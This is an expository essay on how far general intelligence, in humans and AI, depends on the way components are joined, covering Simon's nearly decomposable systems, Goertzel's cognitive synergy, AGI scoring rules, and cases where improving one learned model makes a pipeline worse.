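# How far general intelligence depends on the way its components are integrated

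## What it means for general intelligence to depend on integration

General intelligence is the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Humans are the standard example, but since the late 1990s researchers have also written about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with comparable breadth. Attempts to define the idea usually begin with a list of abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and divides this into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and visual processing. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) also lists ten. Two of these, problem solving and social cognition, are composites, which a system can show only by using several of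 the other eight together.

A list of a system's abilities does not show how they fit together. A machine could have an excellent memory and an excellent planner and still plan badly because the memory delivers its contents in a form the planner cannot use. Engineers can usually split a problem into pieces, build each piece, and expect the pieces to keep their properties after assembly. In *Exploring Core and Periphery Precepts in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, Shadab, Cody and colleagues (2025) argue that this expectation transfers poorly to intelligent systems, whose outputs change the environment that supplies their next inputs. They reason from control theory, so their argument gives reason to doubt the expectation but does not estimate the size of the effect.

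Here, a component is any part of a system with its own function, such as a memory store, a brain region, or a vision encoder (a network that turns pictures into numbers). The mode of integration is how the components connect: what they pass to each other, in what format, when, what controls the exchange, and whether they were trained together.

### General ability and the g factor

Psychologists use "general intelligence" in their own sense, which can cause confusion. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. In 1904 Charles Spearman summarised this pattern with a single statistical factor, g. Kovacs and Conway (2019) point out that g follows mathematically from the correlations between test scores, so it summarises them without explaining what produces them. Psychologists still dispute the explanation, and Conway, Kovacs and colleagues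 (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, deny that g reflects a general cognitive ability.

Serpico and Frixione (2018) argue in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?* that g, in this statistical sense, is a property of a population. In a town of identical people who were all brilliant at everything, test scores would not vary, so there would be no correlations and no g, even though every resident would have general intelligence.

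In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) tested how far the pattern of correlations between people also holds within each person. They had 101 adults in their twenties and early thirties do nine tasks of speed, memory and working memory on about 100 days over six months, then looked at which scores rose and fell together within each person. The g factor was much weaker within people than between them, and the patterns differed from one person to the next. Practice complicates the comparison because it changed what some tasks measured. The correlation between the speed tasks and an established speed test, for example, fell from 0.58 to 0.28. Schmiedek and colleagues therefore also compared the daily data with scores from after the practice period. A strong g factor between people is thus poor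 evidence that the parts of any one person's mind work closely together.

### Nearly decomposable systems

A module is a component that does one kind of work largely by itself and exchanges limited information with the rest. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon made "largely" precise by imagining a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have evened out, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

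Simon wrote the heat flows as a table of numbers, one for each pair of cubicles. The entries are large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles that share no wall. He called any system with such a table nearly decomposable. In such a system, he said, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others over a short period and depends on them only in aggregate over a long one. One thermometer per room is therefore enough to track the building's temperature over the long period.

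If minds have this structure, a researcher can test a module alone and learn most of what it will do inside the whole, at least in the short run. Weak links between modules still matter in the long run, just as heat leaking through the walls between rooms eventually brings them to a common temperature. Simon also suspected that complex systems without this structure may exist but escape our understanding, because following them would require tracking too many interactions at once. Tests of single parts would miss, for example, synergistic information, which an observer can get only from several sources together.

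### The brain and the language model

The human brain looks at least partly modular. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) describes four specialised networks that neuroscientists have mapped. The language network processes words and sentences. The multiple-demand network, in the frontal and parietal lobes, is active during many kinds of demanding tasks, including mathematics and logic. The social reasoning network is used to work out what other people think and feel, and the physical reasoning network is used to work out how objects behave, such as whether a stack will fall.

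Some borders between brain networks are sharp. *Organization of the human cerebral cortex estimated within individuals* (2024) reports a frontoparietal network that responded to a growing memory load across different kinds of material, while neighbouring networks for language and social reasoning did not. Maps that average many brains can hide these borders because the networks' patches sit in slightly different places in each person, as *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* (2026) documents for the side of the frontal lobe. The evidence that the physical reasoning network is specialized is weaker. *Distinct and shared neural resources between processing of dynamic physical objects* (2026) reports that regions that responded more to moving objects than to social agents also responded more when people had to remember more locations in a grid.

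A language model has different components. The software first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. Within each layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text, so a pronoun's position can receive information about the noun it stands for. Neurons, simple units that respond more or less strongly to patterns in the numbers, then transform each position separately. The layer adds its results to the lists and passes them on, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. During training, an algorithm compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts all the layers together.

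Han and colleagues found that the four kinds of task rely on largely distinct neurons in language models, even though nobody assigns neurons to particular tasks. This makes language models a useful second case beside the brain.

### Ways of joining the same parts

A designer can integrate memory into a language model in several ways. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss three, all of which could use the same record of past events. The system can paste the record into the model's context window (the text it processes at one time), search an external database and insert what it finds, or use an adapter, an add-on that keeps adjusting the model's internal weights. A pasted record takes more computation to process as it grows and can overload the model's attention, while a search retrieves entries without the model having learned anything from them.

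Differences of this kind fall under five headings.

Format is the form in which information travels. Language models receive text as tokens, which usually combine several letters. Burnell and colleagues link this lossy format to the models' trouble with spelling, such as their failure to count the r's in "strawberry".

A component's output can be correct but arrive too late for the rest of the system to use. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which has to identify hazards quickly. A detector that recognises every pedestrian a second too late would be accurate on a test of still photographs, but the car would not brake in time.

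Routing and control determine which component works on what, and which information gets through. In people, executive processes do much of this by keeping attention on a goal despite distractions. Kovacs and Conway treat these processes as a bottleneck. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, can still fail a verbal test by losing track of the task. They compare a memory test in which people remember a list of words with one in which people read sentences and remember the last word of each. The second test also requires people to manage two activities at once, and it belongs to the type of test that better predicts intelligence scores.

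A system has feedback when a later result can change an earlier one, as when a program reviews its draft answer and tries again instead of printing its first answer. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, proposes measuring how fast errors shrink over such repeated attempts.

Components can be trained jointly, with errors in the final output used to adjust all of them, or separately, with each learning its own task before assembly. Joint training can still produce specialized parts. Han and colleagues cite a vision network that other researchers trained on both faces and objects, and which split on its own into one subnetwork for each.

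### Measuring integration sensitivity

Integration sensitivity is how much general performance changes when the components stay the same and only the mode of integration changes. P(C, J) is the average score, over many varied tasks, of a system with components C and mode of integration J. The ideal test would measure how much P changes across a range of modes with C fixed, then how much it changes with better or worse components and J fixed, and compare the two.

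The test is hard to run. Joint training changes the components, so comparing it with separate training rarely keeps them fixed. A fair test should also compare only arrangements that a competent designer might choose. Cutting every connection would destroy any system, so that comparison is uninformative.

Commercial AI systems add a further difficulty because their makers often keep the inner workings secret. Burnell and colleagues expect it to become increasingly impractical to isolate a model from its harness (the instructions, tools and software around it), and they recommend testing the two together. They accept that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, much as a person might seem cleverer with a calculator. Measuring integration sensitivity means measuring that dependence, but a harness usually adds new components as well as new connections, and either may raise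 the score.

Suppose a task takes ten steps, each step comes out right 90% of the time, errors are independent, and one uncorrected error spoils the result. The whole task then succeeds about 35% of the time. If each component checks the result it receives before using it, and these checks catch and repair half the errors, each step ends correctly 95% of the time and the whole task succeeds about 60% of the time. To get the same gain without checks, an engineer would have to halve the error rate of every component. The relative gain is larger for longer tasks. At twenty steps, the success rate is about 12% without checks and 36% with them.

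The example assumes that the existing components do the checking, since a separate checker would be an eleventh part, and that checks never damage good work. If checks repaired half the errors but also spoiled one in twenty correct results, success would fall to about 37%. If they spoiled more than one in eighteen, the system would do better without them.

Simon's parable of two watchmakers makes a similar comparison. Both build watches of about 1,000 parts and are interrupted by telephone calls. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls to pieces when he is interrupted. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. If there is a one in a hundred chance of interruption each time a part is added, Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. Without interruptions,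 Tempus would be slightly faster, because Hora's method adds 110 joins. How much the way parts are joined matters can therefore depend on the conditions in which the system works.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Writers on this subject often move between three claims: that integration matters, that losing one component cripples the whole, and that small differences in how components are joined have large effects. One can be true of a system without the others being true. Suppose a system has nine components that each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. If the system follows the majority, it is right about 99.9% of the time, and still above 99% with one component removed. If it answers only when all nine agree, it gives the right answer 39% of the time. Integration therefore matters a great deal in this system, even though losing one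 component under majority rule has little effect.

The claim that integration matters is the weakest of the three. One reason to believe it is Ben Goertzel's idea of cognitive synergy, which holds that processes can help each other past bottlenecks none could pass alone. A system would count against the claim if its scores across many tasks varied no more when its components were joined in many different reasonable ways than when the same test was repeated.

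Hendrycks and colleagues come close to claiming that losing one component cripples the others when they compare a mind to an engine whose weakest components limit its power. Reynolds describes the right test, which is to degrade one ability and see whether the others decline too. If they mostly don't, the claim fails for that component. Han and colleagues mention people who lost a whole brain hemisphere to surgery early in life and developed near-normal cognition. These cases are strong evidence against the general claim, though a child's brain has years to reorganise, and a sudden loss in an adult or a finished machine may do more harm.

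The choice of scoring rule can also settle in advance whether general intelligence depends on integration. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) averaged one set of ability scores for GPT-5, a 2025 language model, in three ways. The scores included a zero for long-term memory storage. The ordinary average was 58%, the geometric mean 16% and the harmonic mean 0%. The geometric mean would also have been zero if Fourati had not replaced the zero score with a tiny positive number. A researcher who chooses the harmonic mean assumes that a system missing one ability has almost no general intelligence, whatever else it can do.

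To test the claim that small differences have large effects, a researcher would change a link a little at a time, adding slight delays or noise, and watch the score. A sudden drop would support the claim, while a gradual decline would count against it. The ten-step task shows why the researcher should test more than one kind of change. If the checks catch 60% of errors instead of 50%, success rises from 60% to 66%. If they still catch 50% but also spoil 5% of correct results, success drops from 60% to 37%, because correct results are nine times as common as errors. In a nearly decomposable system, many changes should have little effect, just as rearranging the heat among the cubicles of one room hardly affects the room next door.

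## Arguments that general intelligence depends closely on how parts are joined

The most detailed argument that general intelligence depends closely on how its components fit together rests on Ben Goertzel's idea of cognitive synergy. Goertzel helped design OpenCog, an experimental system in which several kinds of memory, each with its own learning process, work on one shared store of knowledge. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) used cognitive synergy to explain why AI researchers have no agreed test for being halfway to AGI, though they broadly accept some tests for a finished one, such as sending a robot through university as an ordinary student. One proposed test of partial progress is the coffee test, in which a robot enters an unfamiliar house and works out how to make coffee. Some researchers think only a system well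 on its way to AGI could pass, while others expect that a clever engineer could write a program that passes but does little else.

Goertzel and Wigmore suspect that general intelligence cannot be observed in partial form, though perhaps nobody has yet thought of the right test.

### Why a partial system might look poor

A machine with unlimited computing power could solve problems by trying every possibility, but a real machine cannot, because the possibilities multiply too fast. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (Goertzel, 2018) argues that each kind of memory faces its own version of this problem and needs the others to contain it. Suppose a reasoning process can apply any of 20 rules at each step and needs ten steps to reach an answer. It faces about ten trillion possible chains of rules. If a memory of similar cases narrows the choice to two rules per step, 1,024 chains remain.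 This reduction doesn't require better reasoning or a better memory, only that the memory's suggestions arrive in time and in a form the reasoning process can use.

If components rely on each other in this way, losing a few of them should reduce the system's power by more than their share. For example, a reasoning process without the memory loses far more than a tenth of its power, because it goes back to ten trillion chains.

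Goertzel and Wigmore add that components that work closely together are probably harder to build than stand-alone ones, because each must handle requests from the others as well as its own problems. Their evidence is their experience with OpenCog, where preparing a process for tight integration usually took more work than preparing a similar one to run alone. This is the impression of a single team that was committed to the approach.

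They then suppose that for any task, engineers can build a simple program that does better than an incomplete general system. They call synergy combined with this supposition "tricky cognitive synergy". If it holds, a partial AGI will lose to narrow programs on every test, so developers should not worry much about unimpressive interim results. Two-thirds of an AGI may be no more useful than two-thirds of a brain.

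This advice applies equally to a failing project and a promising one, because poor results halfway through would look the same in both cases. Goertzel and Wigmore accept that they have proved nothing, and say they would celebrate if someone found a convincing measure of partial progress.

### Ten components under two rules

Goertzel and Wigmore illustrate the effect of missing components with an imagined system that needs ten. With all ten, it has human-level intelligence. With eight, it is dramatically impaired, and with six or seven, it can hardly do anything. They give no formula for this decline.

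The first rule takes performance to be the average of the components' values, counting 1 for a component that is present and 0 for one that is missing. A system with eight of the ten components then performs at 80%, which is not a dramatic impairment. The second rule multiplies the ten values, so a single missing component brings performance to zero. That is too harsh to match the illustration, because a system with eight components would be no better than one with six. A milder product fits better, in which the rest of the system partly covers for each missing component, so that it counts as 0.5 instead of 0.

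| Components present | Average | Strict product | Product with half-strength cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 80% | 0% | 25% |
| 7 | 70% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 60% | 0% | about 6% |

The argument holds only if components combine by a product-type rule, in which a missing component scales down what all the others contribute. For example, if a narrow program scores 30% on some task, a system with eight components scores much higher than that under the average rule, but only 25% under the milder product rule.

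A product rule also implies that progress will look slow and then sudden. If all ten components exist but each works at 80% of full quality, the whole performs at about 11%. At 90% quality it reaches only 35%, so the last tenth of quality adds almost two-thirds of the performance. Goertzel predicted a similar pattern in the discussion below the post. He proposed a test in which observers watch systems learn many different tasks that haven't been announced in advance. He expected most AGI programs to do very poorly until they reached a critical level of completeness, and then to improve suddenly. He called this the "AGI Sputnik Moment".

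Both rules describe what happens when components are missing or weak and the connections stay the same. Neither has a term for how the components are joined, so an argument that general intelligence depends closely on integration needs a further claim about the connections.

### Tricky properties

Goertzel and Wigmore call a property of a whole system "tricky" if its existence depends sensitively on the details of how the system is built. They propose that general intelligence under limited computing resources is tricky, and that cognitive synergy is one of the causes.

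However, components that depend on each other aren't necessarily tricky to join. A petrol engine stops without fuel, air or a spark, so it roughly follows the strict product rule, yet engineers have built good engines in many layouts. A mind could likewise need all its major components but work well with many ways of connecting them.

Richard Loosemore, who commented on the post, expected to find this sensitivity inside components as well as in the links between them, which would mean that engineers could not treat a finished memory or planner as a dependable building block. He argued that a slightly better system may need a quite different mechanism, in which case engineers could spend months adjusting the existing one without success. He believed this problem would be common. He recommended staying as close as possible to the design of the human mind, because he thought evolution had already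 found, by trial and error, a range of designs in which small improvements usually need only small changes to the mechanism. Goertzel agreed that most of OpenCog's modules were tricky inside, but thought that careful analysis followed by tuning could still produce a working design.

Neither man had measurements, but large neural networks have since provided some evidence against Loosemore's expectation. Training repeatedly changes a network's internal numbers by tiny amounts, and it works only if small changes in mechanism usually bring small improvements in behaviour. It has worked in networks whose designers paid little attention to the details of human psychology. So in at least one large region of possible designs, small changes can steadily improve a system. Hand-written modules with fixed rules can't be improved gradually in this way, and Loosemore may have been right about those.

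Goertzel's formal model makes the idea of mutual help more precise. A process is stuck when it cannot confidently identify a step likely to bring the system closer to its goals. Two processes have synergy if, in many situations, exactly one of them is stuck. Goertzel also conjectures that translating a problem into the other process's terms, taking the step there and translating the result back should often require far fewer resources than taking the same step without help.

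Suppose a process needs 100 units of computing to complete a step alone, another process can do it with 20, and translating between them takes 10 each way. Using the other process therefore takes 40 units in total. If a different exchange format raises translation to 45 units each way, the total becomes 110 and using the other process is no longer worthwhile, even though both processes are as good as before. Goertzel suggests that processes work well together when they are similar but not identical, because processes that are too alike get stuck in the same places and those that are too different cannot use each other's partial results.

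The model is more a starting point than a result, because its main claims are conjectures. Its measure of synergy would also give a high score to two processes that never communicate but happen to get stuck at different times. Researchers who measure synergy inside trained networks use a different, information-based quantity.

### The integration bottleneck

In 2012 Goertzel argued that no program had human-like general intelligence partly because of an "integration bottleneck". Computers had become fast and researchers had good algorithms for many separate abilities, but they had not learned to fit these pieces together. In a talk on the same theme, *Does the Future of AGI Lie in Cognitive Synergy?*, he attributes this to the way the algorithms were developed. Separate research communities had based them on different theories and tuned them for different tasks, whereas the parts of a brain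 evolved together, like the organs of a body. He adds that no single known algorithm could produce the structures that intelligence needs across a system's whole knowledge, so engineers would have to combine several.

Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher at Reykjavik University, also treats integration as a research problem in its own right rather than a final step after the modules work. Thórisson and Nivel argued in *Holistic Intelligence* (2009) that some functions, such as attention, learning and a sense of time, cannot be modules because they affect almost everything a mind does. They call these functions "transversal".

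Thórisson and Nivel give the example of a household robot that cooks, washes clothes and plays with the cat. While doing one job, it has to notice that the cat has jumped into the washing machine. An attention module added at the end would not help much if the laundry module could not be interrupted. Time raises the same problem. If the robot must reach the bank before it closes, the deadline affects both how fast it must move and how long it can spend thinking. Thórisson and Nivel conclude that designers must build in attention and the handling of time from the start. They would replace fixed components with processes that the system creates and removes as it needs them.

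Thórisson and Nivel predicted that builders who joined hand-made modules would get systems only slightly more complex than those of 2009 before integration became too difficult. The number of possible pairs of modules does grow quickly, from 45 for ten modules to 4,950 for 100. But in a nearly decomposable system of the kind Simon described, most of those pairs barely affect each other, so counting pairs exaggerates the work. Thórisson and Nivel's own evidence is the difficulty of designing computer networks and large desktop programs to run well, but people do build these, though it takes a lot of work.

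Language models support part of this case. Their attention heads and joint training build a form of attention and a form of learning into the whole system from the start, although an attention head does something much simpler than choosing which task to attend to. The learning largely stops after training. Burnell and colleagues observe that many current systems learn only during training or from the text they are given. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero for lasting memory of new experience. Thórisson and Nivel would expect this of a function that designers left until later, though developers may also have had other priorities.

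### The case for learned or loose connections

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning (training by reward), drew a very different lesson from the history of AI in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers began by building in their own understanding of the problem, which helped at first but later held them back. Two general methods, search and learning, eventually won out, and they kept improving as computing became cheaper. Sutton concluded that researchers should stop building in their ideas about the contents of minds and instead build systems that can discover such things themselves.

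This implies that nobody needs to design the links between memory, language and planning. One general learning procedure, given enough computing and experience, will find links that work, and probably better ones than an engineer would choose. On this view, researchers created the integration bottleneck by building the pieces separately.

Language models fit this view well, since the specialised neurons that Han and colleagues found emerged from training alone. But a learning procedure needs a structure to work on, and people chose that structure, including the attention heads. Sutton's examples show that learned solutions tend to beat designed ones, but not how much worse a system would do with the same learning procedure and a different structure.

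Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that general capability does not require a unified mind. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform bounded tasks. The collection is general because some of its services develop new services when a new kind of task comes along. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of workshop slides, Drexler (2019) says that the word "comprehensive" has the same role as "general" in AGI.

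The services in such a collection may need little connection to one another. In one scheme, the system represents tasks and services as lists of numbers in a common space and uses them to match each task with a suitable service. A translation service would not need any information about how a design service works. Losing one service out of ten would then mostly remove the ability to do one kind of task, which is close to the average rule. But when a task passes through several services, one weak service can still spoil the result.

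Drexler revisited the argument four years later in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*. He had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, but language models provided translation, summaries, medical answers and computer code from one general technology. He judged that this significantly, though not decisively, weakened his claim that a single general system would be more complex to build than a set of services. He also noted that developers were connecting language models to tools and to other models, much as he had proposed. Goertzel and Drexler disagreed about how tightly components must fit, but both had expected generality to come from combining distinct components, whereas much of it came from training a single network.

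In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) extend the case for loose coupling to groups of AI agents, programs that can take actions and use tools. They argue that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. In their example, one agent receives a request for a financial report. It asks a second agent to find news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends by running code, and then it writes the summary. Such groups make economic sense because businesses often prefer a cheap specialist to the most capable model. They can also get around the limits of individual agents, such as a short context window or missing tools. This arrangement is close to cognitive synergy, except that it relies on messages between agents rather than a close fit between internal processes.

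Loose connections can still matter a great deal. Tomašev and colleagues write that shared standards for communication may contribute as much to general capability as the skills of the individual agents. They also think a network could suddenly become generally intelligent if someone introduced a better orchestrator, the program that decides which agent does what, even if the specialist agents stayed the same. They reject the idea that the components must be made for each other. The financial report is an illustration rather than an experiment, so it cannot show how reliably such a group would work. Experiments on agent teams are a better guide.

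### How the prediction has fared

Two predictions that follow from Goertzel and Wigmore's view have not held up well: that partial AGI systems should do poorly on almost everything, and that narrow programs should beat them on any test.

Hendrycks and colleagues put GPT-4, from 2023, at 27% of the way to the abilities of a well-educated adult, and GPT-5, from 2025, at 57%. Scores rose in seven of their ten areas between the two models. A strict product rule would give both models zero because both scored zero on long-term memory storage, and even without that area GPT-5's other nine scores multiply to less than 1%. Yet Tomašev and colleagues note that models of that period could reason at doctoral level on some hard problems while making embarrassing mistakes on easy ones. General-purpose models kept improving on many kinds of test through late 2026, unevenly but visibly, with no long stretch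 of failure before a single jump. One model could also do work that had once required a separate program for each task. The prediction was that narrow programs would do better at every task, and they may still do better at some.

One defence of the product rule is that most tests draw on only a few abilities. GPT-5 scored 90% for general knowledge, 100% for reading and writing, 100% for mathematics and 70% for reasoning about new problems. Their product is 63%, so GPT-5 would still get a respectable score on a written test that needs only those four abilities. It should score low on tasks that need most of the ten abilities at once.

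Fourati has some evidence that supports this view. He combined the ability scores under a range of rules, from the ordinary average to the harmonic mean, and averaged the results. GPT-5 scored 24% and GPT-4 scored 7%. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10%, and on a difficult set of reasoning questions GPT-4 scored about 6%. But these are three comparisons between different scales, and the 24% depends on the range of rules he chose.

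Another defence is that a small language model is not a partial system in the relevant sense, because it has the same kinds of parts as a large one and isn't missing any of them. This is a fair point, and it means that the record of language models is not evidence against cognitive synergy. But the prediction would then apply only to systems that engineers assemble from separate components, as in OpenCog, whereas Goertzel and Wigmore had offered it to explain why progress toward human-level AGI is hard to measure at all.

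The most important reply is that training found how to join the components. In joint training, each layer adapts to the outputs of the others. Goertzel described the brain similarly, as a set of parts that evolution had fitted to one another, and nobody infers from evolution's success that the brain's wiring is unimportant. Language models likewise show that a learning procedure can find a good way of joining components, but not that any way would have worked.

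The reply is sound, but it weakens the original argument. If training can find the right way to join the parts, engineers do not have to solve the integration bottleneck link by link, and the case for patience with unimpressive results becomes much weaker. The reply could also make the importance of joining impossible to refute, because any capable system could be counted as one in which training found the right joining. Researchers can avoid this only by measuring integration sensitivity directly.

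### Scoring partial progress

Two research groups have proposed ways to measure what Goertzel and Wigmore thought might be unmeasurable. Hendrycks and colleagues give each of ten abilities a weight of 10% and add up the points, which is the average rule. They took the abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), using a list that existed in advance is an important safeguard because it prevents a developer from succeeding by picking a favourable subset. The paper also points out that the measure covers many areas without requiring a system to transfer its skills to new conditions. Goertzel's proposed test of unannounced tasks was meant to require such transfer.

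Adding up points can hide a severe deficit in one ability. Reynolds objects that a system with 90% for speed earns nine points even if it cannot remember anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a system with no long-term memory storage could score 90% overall and still be severely limited by a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the ten scores beside the total.

*A Bad Definition of AGI* objects that an AGI might make up for a gap with its other strengths and so would not need a score of 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and regard them as brittle. Their main example is a very long context window that stands in for long-term memory but fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. But cognitive synergy also looks, from outside, like one ability covering for another. Whether this is a defect or a strength depends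 on how well it works, which a test that switches off the workaround cannot measure.

Stricter rules also have problems. Fourati considered a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that improves only in long-term memory storage, from 0% to 30%. The ordinary average would rise by only three points, while the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. Much of that increase comes from the tiny number used in place of zero, and a smaller number would make the increase even larger.

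Burnell and colleagues avoid the choice of rule by giving no total. For each of their ten faculties, they would report what share of a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education the system outperforms. If a system beat most people on nine faculties and almost nobody on the tenth, its profile would show that weakness, whereas a sum could still give it a high overall mark. So far they have published a method and some hypothetical profiles, but no results for real models.

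Burnell and colleagues' framework also comes closer to measuring integration. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks combine abilities, as understanding a film takes hearing, vision and working memory, but they have no separate score for combining them. Burnell and colleagues' two composite faculties are close to such a score. If two systems had the same scores on the eight basic faculties but one was much better at solving problems, integration would be a plausible explanation. The comparison would need very precise scores, though, because small differences can compound. If a system's problem-solving score were the product of its eight faculty scores, a system with 90% on each faculty would reach 43%, and one with 88% on each would reach only 36%.

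A low score on a combined task is also hard to interpret. Tom Michael, who works in neuropsychological assessment, wrote in a comment on the 2011 post that tests can reliably show that a brain-injured patient has trouble planning, but rarely show which of the many processes involved has failed. Simpler tests would separate these processes, but they are also the tests that narrow programs pass most easily.

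In *Challenges for Artificial Cognitive Systems*, Gomila and Müller (2012) propose measuring progress by degrees, such as how much variation in lighting, distance or time pressure a system can handle. They reject lists of separate problems because they think cognition calls for an integrated approach, and contests such as robot football because teams can win with tricks that work only there. Under their measure, a partial system can earn credit even when it loses to a narrow one. A narrow program may make better coffee in the kitchen it was designed for, but the more general system should lose less of its skill when the kitchen changes.

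## How a better part can make a system of learned models worse

The average rule and the product rule differ in how much a weak component lowers the system's score, but under both, improving a component never lowers it. In systems built from learned models, improving a component sometimes makes the whole system worse.

In most ordinary software, programmers can replace one part with a better one without disturbing the rest. The specification for a sorting module is to return the same items in order, so a faster module that does the same can replace it. A learned model has no such specification. Its developers supply examples and a score to improve, and training produces a model that scores well but makes particular mistakes. If the developers then train a second model on the first one's output, the second model adapts to those mistakes too. Engineers call this dependence entanglement.

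### Entanglement in an image-captioning system

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied entanglement in a program that wrote captions for photographs. The program had three separately trained components. A visual detector listed words for what was in the photo, with a confidence score for each. A language model turned the list into 500 likely captions without access to the photo. A reranker then picked the caption that best matched the photo.

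One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the image. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score, the language model had used the word in an implausible sentence, and the reranker had picked that sentence anyway. All three components contributed to the mistake, so it makes little sense to ask which one caused it.

In another case, the detector wrongly listed "computer" for a photo of a teddy bear wearing glasses. Removing that word made the caption worse, because the language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses and produced a caption about a person instead. Nushi and colleagues call this non-monotonic error.

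To measure such effects, they paid online workers to correct each component's output for 1,000 photos. They ran the rest of the system on the corrected output and had workers judge the new captions.

| What the workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector: objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector: activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector: objects and activities | 68.0% |
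| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Most corrections helped. The reranker mattered more than the detector, which surprised the system's designers. Correcting the activities, however, lowered the score slightly. The drop was seven photos in 1,000 and could be chance, but individual captions show how a correction can make the output worse. Given a corrected list of activities, the language model sometimes produced nonsense such as "A woman holding an office".

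Nushi and colleagues did not retrain the later components after each correction, so retraining might have solved the problem.

### Self-defeating improvements

*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) calls a model upstream if its output feeds into another model, which is then downstream. The paper shows that a new version of an upstream model can do better on its own test while at least one downstream model does worse on its test, even after developers retrain that model to suit the new version. It calls this a self-defeating improvement.

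"Fixes That Fail" splits the downstream model's avoidable errors into three parts. Suppose the best possible system would be wrong 2% of the time, and the best possible downstream model that has to use this upstream model's output would be wrong 5% of the time. The best model of the type the engineers have chosen would be wrong 8% of the time, and the one they get from training is wrong 12% of the time. The upstream error is then 3 points (2% to 5%), the downstream approximation error is 3 points (5% to 8%), and the downstream estimation error is 4 points (8% to 12%). If an upgrade makes the downstream model worse, at least one of these three errors must have grown.

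Upstream error grows when a new version of the upstream model discards information the downstream model needs. For example, a model that converts photos into lists of numbers to tell cats from dogs might improve by giving all dogs nearly the same numbers. A downstream model that identifies dog breeds would then have little information for telling breeds apart.

Approximation error grows when the downstream model is too simple to use an improvement in the upstream model. Suppose the upstream model assigns each example a point on a plane, and the downstream model can separate two classes only with a straight line. If the old upstream model's mistakes happened to move the classes apart, a more accurate version can arrange the points so that no straight line separates the classes.

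Estimation error grows when the downstream model could use the improvement but has too little data to learn how. In an illustration by Wu and colleagues, the downstream model can draw curved boundaries but has only six labelled examples. Those were enough to find the simple boundary that the old positions required, but they are too few to find the more complicated one that the more accurate positions require.

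When two upstream models feed the same downstream model, part of the upstream error is compatibility error, which arises when one upstream model isn't the best match for the other. The best match depends on the other model's mistakes, so correcting one model's mistakes can make the pair perform worse.

Suppose a program checks whether two photos show the same kind of animal. One model labels the left photo "cat" or "dog", another labels the right photo, and a third receives only the two labels. Of 100 pairs, 25 show two cats, 25 show two dogs, and 50 show one of each. Ten of the dog pairs show two small dogs, which both labelling models mistake for cats. No other pair includes a small dog. Each labelling model is right 90% of the time, but the program gets all 100 pairs right, because the labels still match when both models mistake a dog for a cat.

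Now an engineer replaces the left model with a perfect one. The ten pairs of small dogs are now labelled "dog, cat", just like the 25 pairs that really show a dog and a cat. The third model cannot tell them apart, so even after retraining, the best it can do is answer "different" for all of them and get ten pairs wrong. The program's accuracy falls from 100% to 90% even though the left model's has risen from 90% to 100%. Replacing the right model with a perfect one too would bring the program back to 100%.

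An upgrade can also make the system worse by making two upstream models too similar. If one model improves because its predictions now match the other's, the downstream model loses any information that only the old version supplied.

### Finding cars and pedestrians

Wu and colleagues also found self-defeating improvements in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians using two cameras mounted side by side. An upstream model estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the left and right pictures. A fixed formula then divides a constant by the disparity to get each point's distance, and separate downstream models detect cars and pedestrians in the resulting cloud of 3D points.

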